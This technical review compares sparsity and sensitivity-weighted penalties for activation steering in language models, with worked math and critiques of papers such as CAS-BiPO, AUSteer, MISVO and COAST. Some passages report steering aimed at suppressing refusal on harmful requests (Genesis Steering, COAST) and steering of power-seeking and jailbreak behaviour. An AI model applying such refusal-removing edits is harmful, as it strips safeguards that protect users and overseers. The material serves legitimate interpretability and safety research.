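Take a positive $u$. For positive $x$ the derivative is $x - u + \lambda$, which is zero at $x = u - \lambda$. If $u$ is smaller than $\lambda$, the total rises for every positive $x$, so the minimum is at 0. Negative values work the same way with the signs reversed, which gives

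$$x^* = \operatorname{sign}(u)\, \max(|u| - \lambda,\, 0)$$

The $\ell_1$ penalty shrinks the magnitude of every parameter by a fixed amount and sets parameters smaller than that amount to zero. A squared $\ell_2$ penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2} x^2$, gives $x^* = u / (1 + \lambda)$, where $u$ is the unpenalized value. It divides every parameter by the same number and never makes a nonzero parameter exactly zero, because its slope approaches zero as the parameter does. An $\ell_0$ penalty adds $\lambda$ to the objective for any nonzero parameter, whatever its size. Setting the parameter to zero instead adds $u^2/2$ in lost effect, so the best choice is to keep $u$ unchanged if $|u| > \sqrt{2\lambda}$ and set it to zero otherwise.

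With two parameters, an unpenalised optimum of $(3, 0.5)$ and $\lambda = 1$, the results are:

| Penalty | Best edit |
|---|---|
| None | (3, 0.5) |
| $\ell_1$ | (2, 0) |
| Squared $\ell_2$ | (1.5, 0.25) |
| $\ell_0$ | (3, 0) |

Here, the $\ell_1$ penalty gives the same sparsity pattern as $\ell_0$ but shrinks the one nonzero entry. A researcher can undo this shrinkage by retraining the nonzero entries without the penalty.

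A real loss is more sensitive to some parameters than to others. If the curvature is $c$ instead of 1, the $\ell_1$ penalty subtracts $\lambda / c$, so with a curvature of 10 the entry of 0.5 would shrink only to 0.4. The penalty thus removes parameters that matter little for the *target* effect, which may not be the ones that cause side effects.

Ordinary gradient descent also rarely sets a value to exactly zero, because its steps jump back and forth across it. Researchers who train with an $\ell_1$ penalty therefore usually need a cut-off for treating small values as zero, such as the 0.01 used by Stoehr and colleagues, before they can count the changes.

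### Removing whole layers or positions

An edit with many zero entries can still touch every layer and every token. The *group lasso* sorts the parameters into groups, such as all the entries of the vector added at one layer or one position, and penalises the sum of the groups' lengths:

$$\lambda \sum_g \lVert x_g \rVert_2$$

Let $u_g$ be the unpenalised optimum for one group. Among all vectors of a given length, the one closest to $u_g$ points in the same direction, so only the length is left to choose. That is the $\ell_1$ problem again, with $\lVert u_g \rVert_2$ in place of $u$, and the solution is

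$$x_g^* = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\lambda}{\lVert u_g \rVert_2}\right) u_g$$

If the entries of $(3, 0.5)$ form one group, the group's length is 3.04, and $\lambda = 1$ shrinks it to $(2.01, 0.34)$. The second entry stays nonzero because the length of the whole group exceeds $\lambda$. A group whose optimum without the penalty is $(0.6, 0.6)$ has a length of only 0.85, so both entries become zero.

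The group lasso differs most from the $\ell_1$ penalty when an effect is spread over many entries. Suppose the best vector at one location in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 entries of 0.1, and so a length of 4. With $\lambda = 1$, the $\ell_1$ penalty sets all of them to zero, while the group lasso keeps the vector and shortens it to 3.

### Learned masks

Penalising the number of edits directly is harder. There are more than $10^{200}$ ways to choose 100 of the 4,096 entries in a Llama 2 7B activation, and the count has no useful gradient because it stays the same when a nonzero entry changes slightly. Researchers can instead use a *mask* $m$ of zeros and ones to select which entries of a vector $v$ to apply. The edit is then the entry-by-entry product $m \odot v$, and the number of edited entries is the sum of the mask. During training, each $m_i$ can take any value between 0 and 1, so the sum has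 a gradient. Afterwards, the researcher rounds each $m_i$ to 0 or 1.

Rounding changes the edit. For example, an entry with $m_i = 0.3$ and $v_i = 2$ contributes 0.6 during training but either 0 or 2 afterwards. Lai and colleagues' JoLA, described earlier, uses random gates instead.

### Why raw norms mislead

Many objectives penalise the steering vector $v$, but the vector added to the activations is $\alpha v$. Doubling $v$ and halving $\alpha$ leaves the edit unchanged, yet it doubles the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms of $v$ and quadruples the squared $\ell_2$ norm. If training can adjust both, it can push the penalty towards zero by shrinking $v$ and raising $\alpha$, without changing the model's behaviour. Penalising $\alpha v$ prevents this, as does fixing the length of $v$ at 1.

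The same ambiguity distorts comparisons between finished vectors. *Genesis Steering* (2026) compares vectors for refusal by the smallest dose that flips the model's response. On Tülu-3-8B, the raw vectors had lengths between 2.8 and 5.9. The dose varied little between vectors when measured as a step in activation space, but on one set of harmful requests it ranged from 0.82 to 2.46 when measured as a multiple of each raw vector. Longer vectors looked more efficient by the second measure only because of their length.

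A penalty on $\alpha v$ still treats all layers alike, although the activations at some layers are much longer than at others. The *relative dose*, Raj's measure from the first section, corrects for this:

$$\eta = \frac{\lVert \alpha v \rVert_2}{\mathbb{E}\, \lVert h \rVert_2}$$

Here $h$ stands for unsteered activations at the same layer. A vector of length 5 has a relative dose of 0.5 where activations have an average length of 10, and 0.05 where the average is 100. If the vector is at right angles to the activation, it turns the activation by about 27 degrees in the first case and 3 degrees in the second. Since each block rescales its input, the vector affects the next block mostly through this change in direction. A raw norm penalty is the same in both cases. When training can place edits at any layer, such a penalty tends to favour early layers, where activations are usually shorter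 and a vector of the same length turns them further.

Raj also rescales the vectors for all seven behaviours at a layer to a common length, so that a given $\alpha$ produces a change of the same size for each.

Numerical precision can also affect the relative size of a steering change. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), the average activation at layer 10 of a Qwen model had a length of about 430 with weights compressed to four bits, compared with about 50 at 16-bit precision. Strengths of 40 to 60 therefore correspond to relative doses of only 0.09 to 0.14 in the compressed model. In the uncompressed model, a strength of 7 would give a relative dose of 0.14.

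An average over tokens hides differences between them. If the average length is 10, a vector of length 2 has a relative dose of 0.2, but it amounts to 40% of an activation of length 5 and 10% of one of length 20. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore scales the added vector by the length of each activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert_2\, \hat{v}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ has length 1, so $\alpha = 0.2$ means 20% at every token and layer, in every model. The paper uses this rule for four steering methods that add vectors. Methods that rotate activations or interpolate between them have no directly comparable setting.

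Relative dose still doesn't account for the direction of the change. Raj found that his CAA vectors affected the target behaviour much more than random vectors of the same length.

### A penalty or a fixed radius

Another way to control size is to fix the vector's length and train only its direction. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* does this to search for behaviours without specifying them in advance. The method adds a vector at an early layer and trains it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible.

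A penalty would be awkward here because the training has no target at which to stop increasing the later change. Suppose that change grows by $s$ for each unit of length $r$. With a penalty of $\lambda r$, the best length is zero if $s < \lambda$ and unlimited if $s > \lambda$. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2} r^2$, the best length is $s / \lambda$, which varies with the direction. With a fixed radius, all directions are compared at the same length.

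The drawback is that the edit always has the full length, even when a shorter one would suffice. In the earlier quadratic example, a radius of 2 gives $(1.97, 0.33)$. A radius of 4 gives $(3.95, 0.66)$, which overshoots the unpenalised optimum of $(3, 0.5)$. None of the penalties would cause this overshoot.

The radius also needs tuning. For most examples, the post reports an intermediate "Goldilocks" value at which the text was fluent but clearly different from the unsteered text. Random vectors of the same length typically produced only rephrasings. These are impressions from reading the outputs, not measurements of fluency or side effects.

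### Lasso and group lasso in one layer

In early 2025, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention*, combined the $\ell_1$ penalty (also called the lasso) with the group lasso. They wanted a model to learn a simple task, such as translating single words, from ten examples. They add one vector $\Delta$ to the attention activations of a single layer, at the last token of the prompt, and minimise

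$$L(\Delta) + \gamma \lVert \Delta \rVert_1 + \lambda \sum_{h} \lVert \Delta_h \rVert_2$$

where $L$ is the average negative log-probability of the right answer and $\Delta_h$ is the part of the vector that belongs to attention head $h$. In Llama 3 8B, the vector has 4,096 entries in 32 groups of 128.

On a quadratic loss, the $\ell_1$ penalty first subtracts $\gamma$ from the size of each entry, and the group lasso then shortens each head's remaining vector by $\lambda$, with both stopping at zero. With $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, a head whose unpenalized optimum is $(3, 0.5)$ goes to $(2, 0)$ and then to $(1, 0)$.

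The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected word. The baselines are prompts with zero or ten examples, each with and without a *function vector*, which other researchers extracted from attention heads to represent a task.

| Task | Best baseline | No penalties | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 24.1 | 50.4 | **79.5** |
| English to German | 12.3 | 30.2 | **62.0** |
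| Antonyms | 5.6 | 37.1 | **51.4** |
| Synonyms | 12.4 | 31.4 | **34.9** |

The penalties clearly help, but this may be mostly because they shrink the vector rather than because they make it sparse. Ten examples are too few to determine the vector's 4,096 entries, so any penalty that shrinks it could reduce overfitting. The ablation doesn't separate these explanations, because it removes both penalties at once and doesn't try a squared $\ell_2$ penalty, which would shrink the vector without setting any entry to zero.

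The baselines also look too weak. Plain prompting with ten examples got no exact matches on three of the four tasks, which suggests a problem with the format of the answers. The comparison with fine-tuning is even less reliable. On all three tasks that appear in both tables, the scores for two fine-tuning methods match those for the new method on Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B to three decimal places, so one of the tables probably contains a copying error.

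### Sparse gates

MAT-Steer, from Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, steers for several attributes at once, such as truthfulness and lack of bias. It aims for few active vectors per token, while each vector can be as dense as it likes. A gate between 0 and 1 sets how much of each vector $\theta_t$ to add:

$$h' = h + \sum_t G_t(h)\, \theta_t, \qquad G_t(h) = \sigma(w_t \cdot h + b_t)$$

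Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The main term of the loss measures how far the edited activations from bad answers still are, as a distribution, from the activations of good answers. Three penalties accompany it:

- the squares of the gates on good answers, which need no correction;
- the sum of the gates on bad answers, which is the sparsity term;
- the squared cosine similarity between the vectors, so that they don't cancel each other out.

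After the edit, MAT-Steer rescales each activation to its original length.

The sum of the gates is an $\ell_1$ penalty, but unlike the one in the quadratic example, it does not produce exact zeros, because a sigmoid is never exactly 0. The penalty's slope with respect to the sigmoid's input is $G(1 - G)$, which also approaches 0 as the gate closes. The penalty also depends on how the edit is split between the gate and the vector. When a gate is nearly closed, lowering $b_t$ by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ halves the gate's value. Doubling $\theta_t$ then restores the edit at half the penalty, and no term in the loss limits the length of $\theta_t$.

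On Llama 3.1 8B, MAT-Steer raised accuracy from 49.9% to 61.9% on TruthfulQA, from 48.1% to 57.6% on Toxigen (a test of toxicity) and from 51.8% to 60.3% on BBQ (a test of bias). The best of the nine baselines, which included prompting, fine-tuning and other steering methods, reached 58.6%, 55.9% and 58.1%. An ablation on TruthfulQA added the penalties one at a time:

| Training terms | Accuracy (%) |
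|---|---|
| Main term only | 53.8 |
| Main term and orthogonality | 54.4 |
| Main term and good-answer penalty | 55.5 |
| Main term and sparsity | 56.7 |
| All terms, without rescaling | 59.9 |
| All terms, with rescaling | 61.9 |

Sparsity gives the largest gain of any single penalty, 2.9 points. Nguyen and colleagues never remove it from the full method, but the other two penalties don't seem to make it redundant, because the three penalties' separate gains add up to 5.1 points and together they gain 6.1, even without rescaling. This is the best evidence in any of these papers that a sparsity term helps, though it concerns accuracy on the target task.

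They also compare ways of choosing which tokens to edit. The comparison can't show how much this choice matters, because its unsteered scores match their results for Qwen2.5-7B while its MAT-Steer scores match their results for Llama.

### A learned mask over dimensions

Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, begin with an explicit $\ell_0$ limit: maximise the behaviour while editing at most $k$ dimensions. To make this trainable, their method CAS-BiPO writes the edit as $\alpha (m \odot v)$, with a soft mask $m$ and a vector $v$ of length 1. It takes its behavioural loss from BiPO, which trains steering vectors on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and adds the sparsity term

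$$s\, \lambda_t \lVert m \rVert_1, \qquad \lambda_t = \lambda_0\, e^{\gamma (\tau - \rho_t)}$$

Here $\tau$ is the target share of zeros in the mask and $\rho_t$ is the current share. The weight rises when the mask has too few zeros. With $\gamma = 5$, as in the experiments, a shortfall of 0.2 multiplies the weight by $e \approx 2.7$.

Adjusting the penalty to reach a target sparsity had little effect. For power-seeking in Llama 2 7B Chat, targets of 70%, 80% and 90% zeros produced masks with 66%, 68% and 68%, while a constant penalty produced 67%. The factor $s$ may be the reason. At each step, BiPO trains the vector either to promote the behaviour ($s = 1$) or to suppress it ($s = -1$), with equal probability. If the code follows the formula, half of the steps penalise a large mask and the other half reward one, so the sparsity term cancels out on average. The paper claims to use only 10–30%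 of dimensions, but this is the range it targeted. The power-seeking masks kept about a third of the dimensions, and those for hallucination and jailbreaks kept over 40%.

A judge model rated the steered responses from 1 to 4. At strength 2, the sparse vectors scored 2.86 to 2.87 for power-seeking, compared with 2.94 for ordinary, dense BiPO vectors. Doan and colleagues describe this as keeping 97–98% of the effect, but that ratio includes the score the model would get without steering. A second, smaller judge gave the dense vector 1.79 at strength −1, 2.16 at strength 1 and 2.90 at strength 2, which suggests an unsteered score of about 2. If that is right, the sparse vectors kept 91–94% of the gain. The sparse vectors were better at suppressing power-seeking, scoring 1.51 to 1.56 at strength −2, compared with 1.75 for the dense vector.

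Doan and colleagues also report that the masked dimensions, 26.7% of the total, account for 94.3% of the change in activations one layer later. They take this as evidence that the mask found the dimensions that cause the behaviour. But the residual stream carries every edit forward, so the edited dimensions would show most of the change even if chosen at random. The 94.3% figure is also doubtful, because the paper gives an average change of 0.0381 in the masked dimensions and 0.0174 over all dimensions, which implies a share of 58%.

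### Scaling at most 100 dimensions

AUSteer, the method in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, edits at most 100 individual dimensions of the attention or feedforward activations and uses no penalty. It chooses them by ranking dimensions across the whole model, using up to 1,000 pairs of right and wrong answers. A dimension's score is the larger of $r^{+}$, the share of pairs in which it is higher for the right answer, and $r^{-}$, the share in which it is lower. AUSteer multiplies each chosen dimension by $1 + \gamma_i$, where $\gamma_i$ is $\alpha r^{+}$ if $r^{+}$ is larger and $-\alpha r^{-}$ if $r^{-}$ is larger.

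For example, a dimension that is higher for the right answer in 900 of 1,000 pairs has a score of 0.9. With $\alpha = 10$, AUSteer multiplies it by 10, so a value of 0.2 becomes 2. The edit touches few dimensions but changes them by a lot, since the best values of $\alpha$ ranged from 8 to 100. The paper describes the scaling as preserving each activation's sign, which is true only if $\gamma_i > -1$. For a dimension that is *lower* for the right answer in 90% of pairs, even the smallest of these values, $\alpha = 8$, gives a factor of $1 - 7.2 = -6.2$, which reverses the sign.

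The next table gives average accuracy on five reasoning and arithmetic tasks. SADI scales the activations of selected attention heads, each with 128 or 256 dimensions.

| Model | Unsteered | CAA | SADI | AUSteer, feedforward | AUSteer, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 56.0 | 58.5 | 59.5 | **61.3** | 59.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.2 | 81.1 | 82.1 | **84.0** | 82.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.6 | 80.6 | 80.8 | 81.5 | **83.2** |

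Another experiment ran Llama 2 7B Chat on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, and varied the number of dimensions. This experiment comes closest to testing sparsity alone.

| Dimensions edited | 0 | under 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 70.8 | **82.8** | 77.2 | 73.2 | 70.8 | 70.4 |

Editing more dimensions removes the whole benefit. However, lower-ranked dimensions are also less useful for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, so the quality of the edited dimensions falls as their number rises. A separate test on Gemma 2 9B showed that editing few dimensions helps little unless they are well chosen. When they were chosen at random instead of by rank, average accuracy was 79.1%, less than a point above the unsteered model and almost 5 points below AUSteer.

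### Whether sparser edits disturb less

There is no general geometric reason to expect a sparse edit to change unrelated features less than a dense one. Suppose an edit $\delta$ has the target effect $w \cdot \delta$, with $w = (3, 4)$, and this effect must reach 5. The shortest such edit is $(0.6, 0.8)$, with length 1. An edit to the second entry alone must be $(0, 1.25)$. If unrelated features are equally likely to point in any direction, the average squared change to them is $\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 / d$ in $d$ dimensions, so it is $1.25^2 \approx 1.56$ times as large for the sparse edit. The sparse edit does better only if something important depends on the first entry, which it leaves unchanged. A sparsity penalty doesn't account for this, because it weights every entry equally.

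To test the question on a real model, researchers would have to remove only the sparsity term, match the target effect and then measure behaviour that steering should not change. None of the four papers reports such a test. The closest is a human evaluation of AUSteer's text on two open-ended tasks, where three annotators rated fluency and diversity from 1 to 5. AUSteer scored 0.1 to 0.2 points higher than SADI on each of three models, but on Gemma 2 9B it scored 4.3, compared with 4.4 for a method that edits all 3,584 dimensions of the residual stream. CAS-BiPO has a dense version for comparison, but Doan and colleagues did not test general abilities with either version.

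The case for readability is also mixed. A list of 100 dimensions is short enough to inspect, and AUSteer's lists for different tasks hardly overlap, which is some evidence that they are task-specific. The CAS-BiPO mask that Doan and colleagues analysed has 1,092 dimensions, and identifying them does not show what any of them represents.

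## Penalties weighted by how sensitive the model is to each direction

A squared $\ell_2$ penalty is the same for all edits of a given length, although a model may react strongly to an edit in one direction and hardly at all to an equally long edit in another. To correct for this, researchers replace the squared length $u^\top u$ of an edit $u$ with $u^\top A u$, where the matrix $A$ determines how heavily each direction is penalized. Entesari and colleagues derive $A$ from the model's output probabilities, while Nguyen and colleagues, in their method COAST, derive it from the model's ordinary activations.

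### From KL divergence to a quadratic penalty

For an edit just before the output layer, the weights follow directly from the KL divergence. Adding $u$ to the final activation changes the logit of token $i$ by $\delta_i = w_i \cdot u$, where $w_i$ is the token's row in the output matrix. With $P$ for the original distribution and $Q$ for the steered one,

$$Q(i) = \frac{P(i)\, e^{\delta_i}}{\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\delta}]}$$

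Dividing by $P(i)$, taking the logarithm and averaging over $Q$ gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_Q[\delta] - \ln \mathbb{E}_P[e^{\delta}]$$

Let $m$ and $s^2$ be the mean and variance of the logit changes under $P$. For small changes, $\ln \mathbb{E}_P[e^\delta]$ is approximately $m + s^2/2$. The average under $Q$ is higher than $m$, because steering moves probability towards the tokens whose logits rose most, and it comes to approximately $m + s^2$. Subtracting leaves

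$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} s^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\, u^\top F u, \qquad F = \sum_i P(i)\, (w_i - \mu)(w_i - \mu)^\top$$

where $\mu$ is the average row under $P$, and $F$ is the Fisher matrix. A small edit therefore costs half the variance of the logit changes it causes. With the original model first, the divergence is $\ln \mathbb{E}_P[e^\delta] - m$, which is also about $s^2/2$. This is why the order of the two distributions hardly matters for weak steering.

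An edit that raises every logit by the same amount has a variance of zero, so its penalty is zero whatever its length. The penalty is also close to zero if the edit shifts all the likely tokens by about the same amount, since the variance gives unlikely tokens little weight.

For the three edits to the miniature model from the earlier sections, the approximation gives:

| Added vector | Length | Half the variance | Exact KL divergence (nats) |
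|---|---|---|---|
| $(-1, 1)$ | 1.41 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| $(2, 2)$ | 2.83 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| $(2, 4)$ | 4.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

The approximation ranks these edits correctly even though they are not small. The penalty for an edit in the model's most sensitive direction is more than 70 times the penalty for an edit of the same length in its least sensitive direction.

The approximation can fail badly when steering promotes a rare token. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.001 and an edit raises its logit by 5, leaving the others unchanged. The estimate, half the variance of the logit change, is 0.012 nats. The token's probability actually rises to 0.13, and the divergence with the steered model first is 0.51 nats, about 40 times the estimate. A quadratic penalty computed from the original probabilities is therefore weakest against the promotion of rare tokens, which is the kind of damage people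 put the steered model first to penalize.

### The least disturbing edit

Suppose the Fisher matrix is

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the intended effect requires $u_1 + u_2 = 1$. The cost is $\tfrac{1}{2}(4u_1^2 + u_2^2)$. At the minimum, shifting a little of the edit from one entry to the other must leave the cost unchanged, so $4u_1 = u_2$. Together with the requirement, this gives $(0.2, 0.8)$.

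| Edit | $\ell_1$ norm | Length ($\ell_2$ norm) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.5, 0.5)$ | 1 | **0.71** | 0.625 |
| $(0.2, 0.8)$ | 1 | 0.82 | **0.4** |
| $(0, 1)$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The least disturbing edit is longer than the shortest one, but its sensitivity-weighted penalty is 36% lower because it mostly changes the entry to which the output is less sensitive. The $\ell_1$ penalty is the same for all four edits, although one of the two sparse edits disturbs the output less than the shortest edit does and the other disturbs it much more.

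For a required effect $q \cdot u = \rho$ and an invertible $F$, the solution is

$$u^* = \frac{\rho}{q^\top F^{-1} q}\, F^{-1} q$$

Maximising $q \cdot u - \tfrac{\lambda}{2} u^\top F u$ instead gives $u = F^{-1} q / \lambda$, which has the same direction. Here the penalty weight $\lambda$ changes only the length of the edit.

The Fisher matrix changes as the probabilities change, so one large step isn't exact. In the miniature model, one step that makes "France" lead by 1 adds $(2.92, 4.92)$ and lowers the probability of "ruins" from 0.09 to 0.06. Dual steering reaches the exact minimum, $(2, 4)$, by solving the same equation in many small steps.

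### MISVO

Entesari and colleagues use the Fisher penalty in MISVO (Minimally Invasive Steering Vector Optimization), which searches for a high-scoring response to one prompt at a time. MISVO adds a separate vector $u_t$, initialized to zero, to the final activation at every position $t$ of the response.

At each step, MISVO samples $K$ responses from the steered model and obtains a reward $R_i$ for each. It compares each reward with the average $\bar{R}_i$ of the others, so rewards of 3, 2 and 1 become 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The reward part of the update is then

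$$g_t = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} (R_i - \bar{R}_i)\,\big(w_{y_t^{(i)}} - \mu_t^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $w_{y_t^{(i)}}$ is the output row of the token that response $i$ has at position $t$, and $\mu_t^{(i)}$ is the average row under the steered probabilities there. If an above-average response contains "France" where the miniature model would usually write "Italy", the vector moves along $(0, 1) - (0.62, 0.33) = (-0.62, 0.67)$. The full update subtracts the gradient of the penalty:

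$$u_t \leftarrow u_t + \eta\,\big(g_t - \lambda \hat{F}_t u_t\big)$$

With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 1$ and the matrix from the worked example, the penalty removes 40% of the first entry and 10% of the second at each step.

MISVO estimates the matrix $\hat{F}_t$ by averaging Fisher matrices over the $K$ responses from the first step, and keeps this estimate for the rest of the search. Those responses come from the original model because all the vectors are still zero. MISVO needs no gradients through the transformer, because both parts of the update use only the output matrix and the token probabilities. It returns the response with the highest reward from any step.

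#### What the error bounds guarantee

At a single position, with the preceding response text held fixed, the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\text{steered} \,\|\, \text{original})$ is exactly $F(u)u$, where $F(u)$ uses the steered model's probabilities. The frozen penalty uses the original model's probabilities instead. It also averages over text from the original model and omits each edit's effect on later tokens, which is the noisy part of the sequence-level gradient described earlier.

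Entesari and colleagues bound the combined error. Let $B$ be the largest factor by which the output matrix can lengthen a vector, $V$ the vocabulary size and $\bar{F}_t$ the exact average that $\hat{F}_t$ estimates. The distance between $\bar{F}_t u_t$ and the true gradient is at most

$$3B^3 \lVert u_t \rVert^2 + \sqrt{V} B^3 \lVert u_t \rVert \sum_{\tau < t} \lVert u_\tau \rVert + B^3 \sum_{\tau > t} \lVert u_\tau \rVert^2$$

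Every term in the bound is quadratic in the lengths of the vectors, so halving all the vectors divides the bound by four but only halves the penalty's gradient. The approximation therefore becomes more accurate as steering gets weaker.

The bound gives no useful guarantee at ordinary strengths. The gradient $\bar{F}_t u_t$ is at most $B^2 \lVert u_t \rVert$ long, and the first error term exceeds this maximum once $B \lVert u_t \rVert$ is above 1/3. For Gemma's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, $\sqrt{V}$ is 512, so the middle term exceeds the same maximum once the lengths of the earlier vectors, multiplied by $B$, add up to more than 1/512. These are worst cases, and the actual error may be far smaller. The bound also covers only a single gradient, so errors can accumulate over many updates.

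In an experiment with the 1.2-billion-parameter model LFM2.5-1.2B, more exact versions of the matrix didn't improve the search. The frozen matrix reached a reward of 9.26, compared with 9.06 when averaging over text from the steered model and 8.92 when also using the steered probabilities. Each version was run once, on 500 prompts.

#### Seven comparisons

Entesari and colleagues tested MISVO on open-ended questions from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) and programming problems from MBPP+. A small reward model scored the SHP responses, and the reward on MBPP+ was the share of unit tests passed. They compared MISVO with *best-of-N* sampling, which draws many responses from the unsteered model and keeps the one with the highest reward, and with AISP, which tries random perturbations of the same activations and weights them by reward. All methods used the same number of responses per prompt,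 256 for the two smaller models and 1,024 for the others.

| Task | Model | Best-of-N | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (reward) | LFM2.5 1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | **9.29** |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | **9.56** |
| | Llama 3 8B | 9.78 | **11.07** | 10.80 |
| | Phi-4 14B | 9.81 | 10.00 | **10.25** |
| MBPP+ (% of tests) | LFM2.5 1.2B | 70.3 | 67.5 | **73.9** |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 73.9 | 74.2 | **76.1** |
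| | Llama 3 8B | **73.3** | 70.8 | **73.3** |

For MBPP+, the table shows the better of AISP's two settings. The paper claims that MISVO has the highest mean reward in six of seven settings, but one of these is a tie with best-of-N. MISVO's lead with Gemma on the programming problems is 1.9 points, close to the 2.1-point standard deviation of its score across three runs.

Although MISVO and best-of-N generated the same number of responses, MISVO took 49 seconds per prompt on LFM2.5-1.2B and best-of-N took 24, so best-of-N could have drawn about twice as many responses in the same time. MISVO also needed 10.7 GB of memory, compared with 3.7 GB for best-of-N. On both tasks, the reward that guides the search is also the final score, so some of the gain on SHP may come from exploiting the reward model's errors.

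#### MISVO against other penalties

A smaller experiment compares the Fisher penalty with other penalties and with no penalty, using 100 SHP prompts on LFM2.5-1.2B. The KL divergence, KL(steered ‖ original), is summed over all positions in text generated by the original model.

| Method | Reward | Length of the final edit | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher penalty (MISVO) | **9.60** | 340 | 47.5 |
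| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| Direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| $\ell_2$ penalty | 8.39 | 48 | **0.92** |
| Best of 256, unsteered | 8.89 | – | – |

Compared with no penalty, the Fisher penalty lowered the KL divergence by 71% with no loss of reward. The vectors were 28% shorter, which alone would have lowered the divergence by about 49% if it grew with the square of their length. The rest of the reduction presumably came from a change of direction, though the quadratic rule is only approximate for edits this large.

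The table can't show which penalty is best, because each penalty appears at a single weight. Entesari and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$ in their main runs, but they report no tuning for the individual penalties and give no weights for the $\ell_2$ and direct KL rows. Even equal weights would not make the comparison fair, since a squared length and a divergence in nats have different units. The $\ell_2$ penalty was clearly very strong, as it left almost no steering. A lower weight on it might have given a higher reward at a moderate divergence, and a higher weight on the direct KL penalty might have made that penalty more effective. Entesari and colleagues say that their results do not establish a general frontier between reward and KL divergence.

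The $\ell_2$ row is also odd because the steered model's best response out of 256 scored half a point lower than best-of-N. The steered model diverges from the original by only 0.92 nats over a whole response, so the two should score about the same. The gap suggests that something other than the penalty differed between them.

The divergence column somewhat favours MISVO, because MISVO's penalty and this measurement both use text from the original model. A direct KL penalty usually applies to text from the steered model, where this table doesn't measure divergence. The reward and the divergence may also come from different steps, since the reward is for the best response from any step, possibly an early one, and the divergence is for the final vectors.

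Rewards varied across prompts with a standard deviation of about 3, so an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of about 0.3. That is as large as the gap between MISVO and no penalty. A prompt-by-prompt comparison would be more precise, but the paper doesn't report one.

### COAST

MISVO's matrix applies only to the final activation. COAST, from Nguyen and colleagues, works at any layer because its weights come from that layer's activations. COAST fixes how closely the new activation must align with the target direction and minimises the average squared change to other features.

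Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so this average needs a substitute. One option is a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to break activations down into a list of features. But researchers would have to train one for every model and layer, and adding up the features one by one ignores the fact that some tend to occur together. COAST instead uses the *second moment* of ordinary activations $h$, collected while the model reads general text:

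$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[h h^\top], \qquad \Delta^\top \Sigma\, \Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[(h \cdot \Delta)^2\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the change to the activation. A change is expensive if ordinary activations have large components along it.

For example, take an activation $(0, 1, 0)$ and a target direction $(1, 0, 0)$, and require the new activation to have length 1 and an alignment of 0.6. Rotating the old activation towards the target gives $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Now suppose that the first and third entries tend to rise together in ordinary text, so that

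$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rotation has a damage of 0.40. The best choice is about $(0.6, 0.77, -0.23)$, with a damage of 0.33. Some features involve both the first and third entries, and for these features, lowering the third entry partly cancels the effect of raising the first.

In general, the best activation has no simple formula, because the fixed length and alignment confine it to a sphere. COAST starts from the rotated activation and takes small steps along this sphere in the direction that lowers the damage. In the experiments, these steps slowed text generation by less than 1.5% compared with plain rotation.

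#### When the result is plain rotation

COAST gives the same answer as rotation whenever the damage depends only on how long the change is. The alignment is fixed, so every candidate changes the activation by the same amount along the target direction. Only the change at right angles to the target differs between candidates, and rotation makes this as short as possible. Nguyen and colleagues describe three such cases:

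- the other features point in all directions equally often;
- the aim is to limit the worst possible damage to any feature at right angles to the target;
- the aim is the same, but features may overlap slightly with the target.

The last case covers the common assumption that features in a model are nearly perpendicular. COAST can therefore improve on rotation only if the second moment is uneven in a way that affects the edit.

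#### Small gains over rotation

Nguyen and colleagues compared the two methods on four models. The intended effect was reduced refusal, and they checked for side effects by measuring accuracy on six benchmarks of 100 questions each. The results are averages over a range of steering strengths.

| Model | Reduced refusal (%), rotation | Reduced refusal (%), COAST | Accuracy (%), rotation | Accuracy (%), COAST |
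|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.67 | **52.13** | **65.95** | 65.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.68 | **54.76** | 60.10 | **60.43** |
| Qwen2.5 14B | **7.64** | 6.93 | **71.41** | 71.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.28 | **19.48** | 71.88 | **72.17** |

COAST did better on both measures for two models and worse on both for one. Average accuracy differed by at most 0.33 points. The most consistent gain was on the arithmetic benchmark, where COAST scored 0.3 to 2.3 points higher on all four models.

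The paper also reports that COAST gives up to 20 points more accuracy than adding a vector, at the same level of reduced refusal. Rotation performs almost as well as COAST on average, so most of that advantage probably comes from keeping the activation's length constant rather than from the weighting.

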